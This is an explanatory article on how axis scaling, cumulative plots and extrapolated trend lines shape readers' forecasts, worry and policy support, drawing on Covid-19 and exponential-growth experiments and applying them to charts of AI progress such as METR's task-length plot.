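# How Trend Charts and Axis Choices Affect What People Think About AI Risk and Inevitability

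## What a trend chart shows and what the reader adds

A trend chart plots a quantity against time, usually with dates along the bottom and the quantity up the side, so readers can see whether it is rising or falling and how fast. Newspapers, governments and researchers use such charts for prices, temperatures, infections and, increasingly, the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI). The person drawing the chart chooses how to space the numbers on the vertical axis, whether to plot each period's amount or the running total, and whether to fit a line through the points and extend it into the future, so two charts of identical figures can look very different. Psychologists, political scientists and visualization researchers have studied whether these differences affect what people expect, how much they worry and what they want governments to do.

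Much of the public argument about the pace of AI rests on a handful of charts. The best known comes from METR, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and plots the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article from 2026, technology optimists cite the chart to show that machines will soon match skilled people, and people who fear AI cite it as evidence of coming catastrophe, though it measures neither. Earlier booms also had exponential charts, such as Gordon Moore's, which showed the number of components on a computer chip doubling. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) objects that other famous charts of runaway AI progress often rest on METR's concept and data, and that figures on real use inside AI companies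 look much less dramatic. METR published new evidence in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relayed MIT Technology Review's remark that people had often misinterpreted the original plot because its measures are complex.

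Most experiments on how charts affect people have used subjects other than AI, such as Covid-19 and climate, so applying their results to AI charts is an inference.

### One series, several charts

An invented series makes the choices easier to see. Some quantity starts at 1 and doubles every four months for two years, reaching 64 after six doublings. Because its doubling time is constant, its growth is exponential, meaning that it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, here about 1.19 each month or eight each year.

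| Month | Value | Added in the past four months | Height on a linear axis (0 to 64) | Height on a log axis (1 to 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3% | 17% |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 6% | 33% |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 13% | 50% |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 25% | 67% |
| 20 | 32 | 16 | 50% | 83% |
| 24 | 64 | 32 | 100% | 100% |

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts added. The series stays near the bottom of the chart for a year and then rises steeply, and the last doubling alone, from 32 to 64, takes up half the height. The doubling time was four months throughout, but a reader could easily conclude that something happened in the second year. A chart drawn at month 12, with an axis running to 8, would have shown the same steep rise near its right-hand edge. If the doubling continues to month 36, the value will be 512, and a chart drawn to that height will fit the first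 two years into its bottom eighth.

On a logarithmic (log) axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. The series becomes a straight line of six equal steps. After t months the value is 2^(t/4), and height on a log axis is proportional to the logarithm of the value. The base-2 logarithm of 2^(t/4) is t/4, which goes up by one every four months. Most log axes have labels at powers of ten instead of powers of two, but the line is still straight. A log axis has no zero, because repeatedly dividing a positive number never produces zero.

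The steepness of the line therefore means something different on each chart. On the linear chart, it shows the amount added per month, which averages 0.25 over the first four months and 8 over the last four. On the log chart, it shows the rate of growth, which is a quarter of a doubling per month throughout. If the doubling time lengthened to eight months after month 24, the log line would immediately become half as steep. The linear curve would climb from 64 to 128 over those eight months, still an average of 8 per month, so a reader could miss the slowdown. A linear axis suits questions about amounts, such as how many hospital beds a city will need, while a log axis suits questions about whether proportional growth is speeding up or slowing down.

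The same history also looks different when plotted as additions per period: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The original series is a cumulative plot, which shows the running total to date (the additions plus the 1 at the start). A cumulative plot cannot fall unless something is subtracted. If only 16 were added in the next four months, a chart of additions would fall by half, from 32 to 16, while the cumulative plot would rise from 64 to 80.

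Real measurements scatter, so chart makers often fit a trend line to the data points to summarise their direction. The fit depends on an assumption about shape. A straight trend line implies adding the same amount each period if the axis is linear, and a constant doubling time if it is logarithmic. Extrapolation extends the trend line beyond the last data point, commonly as a dashed line. For the invented series, another year of four-month doublings leads to 512. Adding 32 every four months, as in the latest period, leads to 160, and a doubling time of eight months leads to about 181. All three paths agree with every point up to month 24, although only the path to 512 continues the pattern. On a log axis, that path continues the existing straight line and looks like the cautious choice. On a linear axis, it needs a chart eight times as tall at the same scale.

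### From the page to an opinion

A dashed line on a trend chart draws an extrapolation that readers would otherwise make, or not make, on their own. Education researchers have long separated this step from others in reading a graph. Citing work by Curcio and by Friel and colleagues, *Curriculum-Based Measurement progress data* distinguishes reading the data (extracting a figure), reading between the data (seeing relationships) and reading beyond the data (making inferences or predictions). *Limitations of the S-TOFHLA in measuring poor numeracy* gives examples from a standard test of graph literacy. Test-takers look at a line graph of a fictional disease, estimate the percentage of people who had it in 2000, say when the increase was higher, and guess the percentage for 2010.

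These questions correspond to reading a value, judging growth and forecasting. A chart may also affect three things less directly tied to its data: how worried a reader feels, whether the reader believes the outcome is inevitable, and whether the reader supports a policy. Suppose the invented series counts cases of a new disease, in thousands. Reading a value means finding that there were 16,000 cases at month 16. Judging growth means deciding whether the disease is spreading steadily or faster and faster. Both answers are defensible, because the number of cases added each month grows while the doubling time stays the same. Forecasting means estimating the number of cases at month 36.

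Worry depends on other things, such as how dangerous and how near the disease is. It is part of what researchers call risk perception, which is how likely, severe or worrying a person judges a danger to be. Perceived inevitability is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever people do. This is stronger than a forecast, because someone can expect 512,000 cases on present trends and also think that a vaccine would prevent most of them. Policy support, meaning stated agreement with a government measure, also depends on what the measure costs and whether people trust it to work. A reader convinced that the outcome is inevitable might see little point in the measure.

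People do not necessarily go through the stages of reading a chart in order, and a steep line may alarm someone who has not read the numbers. *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* (Wijnker, Burger and colleagues, 2026) describes a looking phase, in which people glance at heights and the steepness of lines and form a preliminary conclusion, followed by a reading phase, in which they turn to titles, labels and numbers. Readers with little interest may stop after looking, and those who go on seldom abandon their first impression. If so, many people draw conclusions from a log chart's slope without noticing that the axis is logarithmic. But the paper takes this account from earlier literature, and the account fits poorly with the paper's own think-aloud study, in which ten Dutch vocational students mixed estimating with calculating from the start. *Do Visualization Literacy Assessment Tests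 Account for High-Level Visualization Comprehension?* (2026) also treats the overall message that viewers take from a chart as separate from their skill at extracting values.

The reader also brings knowledge to the chart. *Decision making with visualizations* (Padilla, Creem-Regehr and colleagues, 2018) proposes a model in which a viewer encodes the picture, searches memory for a familiar type of graph that matches it, combines the two into a message and then makes a decision. The decision may be quick and nearly effortless or slow and deliberate, and long-term memory can influence every step. One of the paper's examples is a graph with an inverted vertical axis, where a population seems to collapse when a predator arrives, until the viewer notices that the higher numbers are at the bottom. Readers used to linear axes have to make a similar adjustment for a log axis. Even readers who understand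 the axis can have difficulty, because people tend to underestimate how fast a repeatedly multiplying quantity grows, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias.

### How a survey experiment works

Researchers mostly use survey experiments to find out whether a design choice changes any of these judgements. They randomly assign respondents to see different versions of some material, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and prior worry, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the material. A control group sees a neutral version or none of the material. Without a control group, a researcher can learn that readers of two charts answer differently, but not which chart changed people's views.

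In early April 2020, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Canadians for *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (2020). One group saw cumulative Covid-19 cases in Canada on a linear axis, another saw the same cases on a log axis, and a control group saw no chart. All then rated their support for the stay-at-home instruction from 0 to 10 and said when they expected the government to let nearly everyone return to work. The three groups gave essentially the same answers.

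The effect size is how far apart the groups' answers are. Researchers may give it in the units of the question, such as half a point out of ten. They may instead divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread, so that they can compare studies with different questions. By convention, 0.5 standard deviations counts as a medium effect. Wijnker and colleagues calculated that a study needs 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Researchers usually also report a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data.

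A null result, in which the effect cannot be distinguished from zero, means little if the sample is small. Sevi and colleagues had about 830 people per group, which gave them a good chance of detecting an effect of about a seventh of a standard deviation, so a sizeable effect on these respondents is unlikely. It is less clear whether other people at another time would have responded. The researchers suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds, or had already seen so many charts of both types that one more added nothing, but they could not tell which explanation was right. Also, 54 per cent of respondents gave the stay-at-home instruction the full 10 points, which left little room for an alarming chart to raise support.

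### Effects that stop partway

A chart can change what people see in the data without changing what they think about it. The psychologist William McGuire's model of persuasion allows for this. As *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* summarises it, people have to notice a message, then understand it, then accept it, and some drop out at each stage.

Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading graphs in context*, measured how a chart's axis affects both people's estimates of an increase and their judgment of whether it is good or bad. They showed 247 American adults a line chart of a fictional bird population in Denmark. For some the vertical axis began at zero, and for others it began higher up, which made the rise look steeper. Some read that the bird was endangered, and others that it was an invader damaging the ecosystem. The steeper-looking chart raised estimates of the increase by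 about 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.9 to 12.4), when the correct answer was about 16 per cent. On a five-point scale from very bad to very good, the choice of axis shifted people's ratings of the situation by 0.25 points, while the choice of story shifted them by 1.86. The steeper-looking chart moved ratings towards "good" under both stories, even the one in which more birds was bad news.

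Driessen and colleagues' figures give only weak support for their conclusion that the axis effects vanish once graph literacy is taken into account. In the fuller model, the axis coefficient is the effect for someone who scores zero on the literacy test. At the sample's average score, the model still implies a difference of about 9 points in the estimates. The axis distorted people's sense of how large the increase was, but had much less effect on whether they liked it.

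Figures given in words can also fail to change attitudes. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments, run over 11 years, that told Americans what share of the population was born abroad. The information lowered people's often exaggerated estimates but had little effect on their attitudes towards immigration. The researchers suspect that the attitudes may cause the exaggeration, rather than the reverse. Many people hold settled views on immigration, though, and Driessen and colleagues cite earlier work in which charts more easily persuaded people without strong opinions. How far the finding applies to AI depends partly on how settled opinions about AI are.

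The immigration experiments also show that a single result can be unreliable. In an earlier version of the paper, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) reported that correcting people's guesses in 2006 moved their views 0.24 points towards restricting immigration on a five-point scale, while giving people the correct figure in 2008 moved their views 0.29 points the other way. Both results only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. When they combined two further experiments from 2010, the effect of the information was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

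## How people read exponential growth on linear and log axes

Exponential growth bias affects the most basic use of a trend chart, predicting where the line will go. A log axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, which should be easier to extend. But experiments on log axes have produced conflicting results, largely because they asked people to do different things with the chart.

### How large the bias is

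Someone who extends the last step of the invented series in a straight line expects 160 a year later, but continued doubling would give 512. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria, who published the founding experiments in 1975, described such errors with a formula. If V is the latest value, g is the factor by which the quantity multiplies each period, and n is the number of periods ahead, the true future value is V × g^n. The biased forecast is V × g^(βn), where β lies between 0 and 1. Someone with a β of 1 compounds correctly, and a lower β means the person expects less growth. A forecast of 160 corresponds to a β of about 0.44, as if the person expected 1.3 doublings instead of three.

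Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, compare this formula with a later one by Levy and Tasoff, in which a forecast is a weighted average of the true value and the value without compounding. A person who ignores compounding altogether adds 100 per cent of the original 64 each time and forecasts 64 + 3 × 64 = 256. Levy and Tasoff's formula therefore cannot produce a forecast as low as 160. Both formulas describe people's answers without explaining how people arrive at them.

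In Wagenaar and Sagaria's best-known task, people saw a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and estimated its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives the correct answer as 22,026. According to a summary by the legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 per cent of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that the fitted β was typically below 0.2. Their full formula also has a multiplier, which came out at 1 or slightly more. A β of 0.2 and a multiplier of 1 give a forecast of about 400, which is lower than the 613 that comes from repeating the last year's rise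 of 93 five times.

Showing people more of the series did not help, as the title of the 1978 paper indicates. But Timmers and Wagenaar found that people judged exponential change considerably better when the numbers fell, as in an index that drops from 22,026 to 403 over five years and should reach 3 five years later. With falling numbers, about a quarter of participants in the numerical versions met the statistical standard for a correct forecast.

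The wording of the growth rate also affects people's estimates. In late March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 students, mostly at Swiss universities and none in science or engineering, to imagine a country with 974 infections. Some read that infections were growing by 26 per cent a day, others that they were doubling every three days, which is practically the same rate. At that rate, the country would have about a million cases after 30 days. The median estimate was 15,000 among students given the growth rate and 256,000 among those given the doubling time, equivalent to a β of about 0.4 and 0.8. For a slower outbreak that would reach about 13,000 cases, the medians were 5,000 and 15,000. Students also vastly underestimated how many infections a country could prevent by slowing the spread from the higher rate to the lower one. So the bias can make a danger look smaller and a remedy look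 less useful.

Knowing about the bias gave these students little protection. More than four in five thought that most other participants had guessed too low. People are less perceptive about their own accuracy. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes and colleagues, 2019) found that participants who were paid for accuracy still strongly overrated how accurate their answers were. The researchers note that a pocket calculator can correct arithmetic errors but not a misunderstanding of how compounding works.

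### Conflicting results on log axes

In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler and colleagues proposed that a log axis would let people forecast an epidemic by extending a straight line, and their participants did make more accurate estimates with one. But in a 2020 Covid-19 experiment by Romano and colleagues, people given a log chart were worse at both describing and predicting the growth.

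Melnik-Leroy and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that linear and log axes suit different tasks. They recruited 99 students in Vilnius, about half studying foreign languages and half computer science, and analysed the answers of 95. Each student saw one chart of made-up daily Covid-19 cases in Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland, with either a linear or a log axis. In this data, Spain and the Czech Republic had large outbreaks, the Czech one starting later, and Finland had a small one. All the students answered the same five questions, four of them multiple-choice.

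| Question | Correct with linear axis | Correct with log axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which of two intervals did Spain's daily cases increase more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

The linear axis was much better for describing the data, and the log axis for recognising which outbreak the Czech one resembled. Only about 24 students from each field saw each chart, so the percentages are rough, but gaps this wide are unlikely to be due to chance. Students did not do well with either axis on the fifth question, where they had to give the number of Czech cases on day 10.

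### Spotting a difference in growth

On the linear chart, the Czech outbreak was still low and looked like Finland's, which is why two in five students matched it with the wrong country. On the log chart, the students only had to compare slopes, which they could do without reading any numbers. This is probably why so few made a mistake.

Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024) tested this kind of judgement on a larger scale in *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*, using a method modelled on the police lineup. Participants looked at 20 small scatter plots, 19 from one growth curve and one from another, and picked the plot that looked most different. The task requires no understanding of exponential growth or logarithms, and guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time. The researchers used curves with high, medium and low curvature,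 which gave six pairings of odd plot and background, and showed each pairing on both linear and log axes. In March 2022, 311 people recruited online made 3,958 judgements. They found the odd plot 47 per cent of the time on the linear axis and 65.3 per cent on the log axis.

Accuracy varied widely between pairings, from 3.3 per cent (worse than guessing) to 91.6 per cent on the linear axis and from 46.6 to 89 per cent on the log axis. When the odd plot was strongly curved and the rest were nearly straight, the axis made no difference. When the curvatures differed only slightly, people were usually more accurate on the log axis. The one exception was a moderately curved plot among nearly straight ones, which people found more easily on the linear axis.

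Robinson and colleagues explain the exception by noting that the log axis makes the moderately curved data look nearly straight and bends the nearly straight data the other way. Participants therefore had to find a line among curves, which earlier research had found harder than finding a curve among lines. If this explanation is right, the log axis is particularly useful for anyone watching for a change in the doubling time, because a bend in a straight line is the easier kind of difference to see.

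That last step is an inference, because the lineups did not test growth rates directly. If the researchers had plotted faster and slower exponentials, people could have picked the odd one out by where it ended. So the researchers adjusted all the curves to run from about 10 to 100, partly by adding or subtracting a constant, and tested whether people could see differences in how sharply the curves bent. The adjusted data were therefore not pure exponentials, which would all have been straight lines on the log axis and differed only in steepness.

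### Continuing a curve

In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to forecast how trends in scatterplots would continue. The data grew linearly or exponentially, on a linear or log axis, with varying amounts of random scatter around the trend. Participants answered by pointing to a position on the chart or giving a number. They extended linear trends accurately. When the data were scattered, they consistently underestimated exponential trends with both response methods, though the log axis reduced the error.

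When the points lay exactly on the curve, people could extend an exponential well even on a linear axis, which counts against the idea that they simply think in straight lines. In *La perception des graphiques*, a 2025 lecture course at the Collège de France, Dehaene describes an earlier experiment in which he and Ciccione asked people to continue several types of curve that all ended with the same slope. Participants adapted their answers to the type of curve, whereas merely extending the final slope would have produced the same answer each time.

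Ciccione and colleagues suggest instead that people sometimes mistake scattered exponential data for a quadratic, a curve whose steps grow by a constant amount. The last two steps in the invented series were 16 and 32. Someone who read it as a quadratic would notice that growth was accelerating but expect the next three steps to be 48, 64 and 80, reaching 256, half the true value. Scatter cannot be the only cause of the bias, though, because Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants made enormous errors with a series that had almost none.

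Drawing experiments have produced results similar to those of Ciccione and colleagues. In *Pandemics, Graphics, and Perception of Log Scales*, a talk about their wider project, Robinson, Howard and Vanderplas (2022) describe asking participants to use a mouse to complete trends on charts whose data stopped halfway or three-quarters of the way across. The exponential data grew at one of two rates and appeared on both linear and log axes. At the slower rate, the axis made little difference. At the faster rate, people drew lower forecasts on the linear axis than on the log axis, though they still underestimated growth somewhat on the log axis. The researchers had expected much worse forecasts when the data stopped halfway, and were surprised by how little the accuracy of the final values fell.

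When people have to forecast a number, a log axis can replace underestimates with overestimates. The correct answer to Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' fifth question was 640 cases. With the linear axis, language students answered 282 on average and computer science students 414. With the log axis, both groups guessed too high. The researchers' regression puts the difference between the axes at about 756 cases, which implies an average of roughly 1,100 for the log chart. The average answer was too low on the linear chart and too high on the log chart, each by a factor of a little under two. The researchers conclude that the log axis is better for prediction, but their evidence is the choice between Spain and Finland. They argue that overestimating is often the safer mistake in an epidemic, which may be true, but the log axis did not make the numerical forecasts more accurate.

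Misreading the axis could account for part of the excess. On a log axis, 640 lies about four-fifths of the way from 100 to 1,000. A student who extended the line perfectly but assumed the scale was linear between those labels would have read the value as about 825.

### Reading values and comparing intervals

The same mistake explains many of the wrong answers to the first question. Spain's value on day 6 was about 300, which is roughly halfway between the labels for 100 and 1,000 on the log axis. With that axis, 62 per cent of the computer science students and 31 per cent of the language students chose 500. They made this error even though the chart had small unlabelled tick marks between the labels, whose uneven spacing should have shown that the axis was not linear. Heckler and colleagues had earlier found that people tend to mistake a log axis for a linear one when it lacks such marks.

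How accurately people read a value also depends on its size. Suppose one chart has a linear axis from 0 to 1,000 and another a log axis from 1 to 1,000, and a reader misjudges a point's height by 2 per cent of the axis. On the linear chart the error is always 20, which is about 2 per cent of a value of 900 but 100 per cent of a value of 20. On the log chart the error is always about 15 per cent, or 3 at a value of 20 and more than 130 at 900. Robinson's third experiment, which used fictional creatures that multiply exponentially, fits this pattern. Participants' estimates of the population in a given year varied much more on the linear axis. But Robinson's dissertation, *Human Perception of Exponentially Increasing Data Displayed on a Log Scale* (2022), concludes that people estimated large values less accurately on the log axis, because they rounded and settled on nearby reference points.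 These large values are the latest and most newsworthy ones on an exponential trend chart.

Comparisons between intervals cause a different problem, because everyday phrases such as "grew more" can refer to amounts or multiples, and the two axes encourage different interpretations. In the Vilnius experiment, 52 per cent of students with the log chart said that Spain's cases had increased equally in two intervals, although the later interval had added more cases. The researchers treat this as a misreading of the axis. But the question asked when the number "increase[d] more", and the two steps were about equally tall on the log chart, which means cases had multiplied by about the same factor in each. Some students may have been correctly comparing proportional growth. Even when Robinson and colleagues asked explicitly by what factor a population had grown, a large share of participants misunderstood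 the question.

Readers can misjudge ratios even on a log axis, which displays them directly. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) tested charts for values that span many powers of ten. Two less familiar designs outperformed log axes when participants estimated how many times larger one value was than another.

Even ecologists, who often use log axes in their work, interpreted graphs more accurately when the axes were linear, according to a 2018 survey by Menge and colleagues. But as Robinson and colleagues describe the survey, the common misconceptions involved graphs with log scales on both axes. A straight line on such a graph means that one quantity varies as a power of the other, not that it doubles steadily over time. The survey is good evidence that scientists misread log axes, but weaker evidence about ordinary trend charts, where only the vertical axis is logarithmic.

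Most of the findings are compatible when separated by task. A log axis helps people see whether two trends grow similarly and continue a fast-growing one, but makes it harder to read large values and judge how much was added in each interval. To forecast a number, people have to continue the line and then read a value off the axis, so a log chart can help with the first step and mislead them at the second. Romano and colleagues found that log readers predicted worse, which does not contradict Hutzler and colleagues' finding if those readers went wrong when reading the axis, though differences in the data and questions may also have contributed.

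### Mathematical knowledge and training

In Ciccione and colleagues' experiments, people with more mathematical knowledge underestimated scattered exponentials less. Wagenaar and Sagaria had earlier found that neither mathematical sophistication nor experience with growth processes helped. In *Lost in Magnitudes*, participants' ratings of their own numeracy and their familiarity with log axes correlated at most weakly with performance. The Vilnius computer science students rated their mathematics higher than the language students did, felt more confident and found the questions easier, but initially did no better.

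They did learn faster. After the first round of questions, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed every student two slides about the type of chart they had used. The researchers told the log-chart students that each main label was ten times the one before and that the marks between labels were unevenly spaced. They told the linear-chart students that outbreaks can differ in size and timing. The students then answered the same questions again, using charts with more labels and gridlines.

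On the log chart, the share of students who read Spain's value correctly rose from 35 to 89 per cent among the computer science students, but only from 50 to 58 per cent among the language students. Both groups also got better at comparing the two intervals, with the computer science students rising from 42 to 96 per cent and the language students from 42 to 73 per cent. On the linear chart, correct matches between the Czech outbreak and Spain's rose from 61 to 93 per cent. The average forecast for day 10 rose from 414 to 615 among the computer science students, close to the correct 640, and from 282 to 406 among the language students.

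These are large gains for two slides, but some of them may have had other causes. The experiment had no group that answered the questions a second time without seeing the slides, and being invited to reconsider an answer may prompt people to look more carefully. The researchers acknowledge that, regardless of content, the slides may have worked by making students pay attention. The extra labels could also account for much of the improvement, since a student who can see 300 marked on the axis doesn't have to know how a log axis is spaced. Dehaene recommends dense labels on log axes to help with this problem, along with drawing the best-fitting exponential through scattered data.

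## Whether a log axis changes worry and policy support

In spring 2020, newspapers and governments had to choose between linear and log axes for their Covid-19 charts. *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (Ryan and Evers, *BSP Journal* Volume 6 Issue 2, 2020) looked at the coverage in three major newspapers. Linear axes were more common, but all three newspapers also used log axes, and the Financial Times used one for its main tracker. A log axis flattens an exponential curve, so it might make an epidemic seem less dangerous and strict measures less necessary.

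Three teams tested this on the public that spring and reached conclusions that appear to conflict. Romano and colleagues reported that the axis changed both worry and policy preferences. Ryan and Evers reported that log axes lowered people's sense of danger and their support for restrictions. Sevi and colleagues found that neither type of chart made a difference. Much of the conflict comes from how the teams analysed the answers.

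### Deaths in the United States

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,074 US residents for *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, starting on 18 April 2020. About half saw a chart of total US Covid-19 deaths since mid-February on a linear axis, and the rest saw the same data on a log axis. Participants then rated their worry about the health crisis and the economic crisis on five-point scales. Next, they answered four policy questions: whether they supported closing non-essential businesses, how long they would keep those businesses closed, how often they would wear masks supplied by the government, and whether they would support a tax to pay for the masks. The researchers tested understanding of the chart only after these questions because they wanted the opinions people form when they read the news without studying the graph.

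The log chart was much harder to understand. In a blog post about the experiment, Romano, Sotis and colleagues say that 40.66 per cent of log readers and 83.79 per cent of linear readers knew which of two successive six-day periods had the larger increase in deaths. Guessing would have produced about 50 per cent, so many log readers must have had a reason to choose the wrong period, probably that the earlier one looked steeper on the log chart because proportional growth was slowing. Some may have been comparing multiples instead of amounts, as some of the Vilnius students may have done. The regression results imply that about 10 per cent of log readers and 92 per cent of linear readers correctly answered a similar question about a fictional infection.

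The latest total was 39,014 deaths, and people also had to forecast the total a week later. The average forecast was 71,250 among log readers and 63,429 among linear readers, and the actual total was 54,256. The researchers counted a forecast as accurate if it fell between about 49,200 and 62,600, the range a standard statistical model gave. About 30 per cent of log readers and 41 per cent of linear readers were accurate. Log readers were about as confident in their answers as linear readers.

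The particular log chart may have contributed to these errors. It came from Worldometers, and a reader of the blog post pointed out that its axis had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000, where all the recent figures lay. The researchers suggest that the higher number at the top of the log axis may have pulled forecasts upwards. Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020) argues that most people do not understand how a log axis works between 10,000 and 100,000, whereas the linear chart clearly shows the last point at about 40,000. Romano and colleagues replied to the reader that they had chosen a chart from a popular site to make the experiment realistic, and accepted that a different log chart might have produced different results.

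According to the paper's published conclusions, people who saw the linear chart worried more about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer than people who saw the log chart, but they supported the closures less strongly and would wear masks less often. These conclusions depend on which of the paper's analyses is used. The simplest compares the two groups' answers, while a fuller one also adjusts for other survey answers, called controls.

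| Outcome | Linear compared with log, no controls | Linear compared with log, all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about the health crisis | 1.15 (p = 0.081) | 1.39 (p = 0.038) |
| Support for closing businesses | 1.04 (p = 0.621) | 0.65 (p = 0.012) |
| Frequency of wearing supplied masks | 1.00 (p = 0.970) | 0.70 (p = 0.029) |
| Support for a mask tax | 0.98 (p = 0.780) | 1.36 (p = 0.046) |
| Time until businesses reopen | 2.3 days longer (p = 0.464) | 14.7 days longer (p = 0.037) |

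The first four rows give odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and a ratio above 1 means that readers who saw the linear axis tended to choose higher ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the axis had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

Without controls, the axis made almost no difference to any of the policy answers. People who saw the linear axis were slightly more worried about the health crisis than those who saw the log axis, by roughly 0.08 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The survey found no effect on worry about the economic crisis. If the six attitude questions were independent and the axis affected none of them, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one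 p-value as low as the one for worry about the health crisis.

### Why the controls are a problem

Controls can make an experiment's estimates more precise, and age and education are safe ones because a chart cannot change them. But Romano and colleagues also controlled for whether people had understood the chart, how accurate their forecasts were and how confident they felt, and the policy analyses controlled for worry too. The axis could have affected all of these, and it certainly affected understanding.

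Controlling for understanding means comparing people who answered correctly about the linear chart with people who answered correctly about the log chart, and likewise for those who answered wrongly. Random assignment made the two full groups alike, but not these subgroups. Nearly everyone shown the linear chart of the fictional infection understood it, so those who answered correctly were mostly ordinary people. Only one in ten of those shown the log chart understood it, and they were probably unusually careful or good with numbers.

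An invented example with similar success rates shows what can go wrong. In it, each group has 100 people of three types, and the chart doesn't affect anyone's support for closing businesses.

| Type of reader | Number in each group | Correct on log chart | Correct on linear chart | Support for closures (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | Yes | Yes | 4.5 |
| Ordinary | 82 | No | Yes | 4.0 |
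| Careless | 8 | No | No | 3.0 |

Average support is 3.97 in both groups. Among people who answered correctly, it is 4.5 for the log readers, all of them careful, and 4.05 for the linear readers, most of them ordinary. Among people who answered wrongly, it is 3.91 for log readers and 3.0 for linear readers. A researcher who controlled for understanding would therefore conclude that the linear chart lowers support, even though the choice of chart did not affect anyone's support.

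The results with controls are similar. In the analysis of closures, people who understood the fictional chart supported closures more, and linear readers appear to have supported them less. The two estimates also have opposite signs for every other outcome in the table. For example, people who understood the chart wanted businesses to reopen about 16 days sooner, while linear readers appear to have wanted them to reopen about 15 days later. Understanding was 82 percentage points higher among linear readers, which accounts for 13 of those 15 days. The remainder is close to the 2.3-day difference in the simple comparison.

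The axis may have had two real effects that cancelled out, one through understanding and another through the look of the curve. The survey cannot establish this because it cannot rule out that traits such as carefulness influence both understanding and policy views. Even if both effects were real, a newspaper that changed its axis would produce both at once, so the simple comparison is still the best guide to what would happen. The fuller analysis also leaves out about 12 per cent of respondents, apparently because they had not answered every question, which could make the groups less alike.

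Romano and colleagues suggest that people who saw the linear graph worried more but supported closures less because its curve kept rising, which led them to expect a long crisis in which closures could not last and masks would have to be rationed. When a reader of the blog post asked about the apparent contradiction, the researchers said they had not expected this result and that some of their findings went against their preregistered hypotheses. The combination may not need explaining, since the simple comparison shows no difference in support for closures or in mask use.

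### Judged growth, danger and the need for restrictions

Ryan and Evers asked questions tied more closely to the chart. In Study 2, 891 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online job marketplace, looked at charts of total Covid-19 cases in four countries, starting with the United States. Each person saw either linear or log axes throughout. Some saw each country alone, while others saw it alongside the ten countries with the most cases. For each country, they used seven-point scales to rate whether the number of new cases per day would rise or fall, how dangerous the virus was to that country's citizens, and whether the government should ban gatherings, close non-essential businesses and ask people to stay at home.

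Ratings were lower with log axes on all three questions, probably by 0.62 points for growth and 0.34 points each for danger and policy. These estimates are double the regression coefficients in the article's supplement (−0.31, −0.17 and −0.17) because the researchers probably coded the linear chart as −1 and the log chart as 1, which makes each coefficient half the difference. The supplement doesn't include the coding, and if they used 0 and 1, the coefficients would be the whole differences. However, the margins of error fit −1 and 1 better. With two evenly divided conditions coded that way, the coefficients for each condition and for their interaction should be equally precise, as they are here. With 0 and 1, the interaction would be noticeably less precise.

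The supplement also describes three appendix studies. Appendix Study 3 asked 265 people about single-country charts and gives average ratings, which require no conversion.

| Study and type of chart | Participants | Growth | Danger | Need for restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, all charts | 891 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Study 2, one country per chart | About half of the 891 | Similar to all charts | 0.20 | 0.21 |
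| Appendix Study 1 | About 740 | 0.52 | 0.20 | Not asked |
| Appendix Study 3 | 265 | 0.82 (5.30 and 4.48) | 0.18 (5.85 and 5.67) | 0.26 (5.42 and 5.16) |

The table shows how many points lower the ratings were with log axes than with linear axes, with both averages in brackets where Ryan and Evers give them. The growth question in Appendix Study 3 was worded differently and was about how quickly cases would grow. On danger and policy, the single-country results from Study 2 are close to the averages from Appendix Study 3, which supports the assumption about how the researchers coded the conditions.

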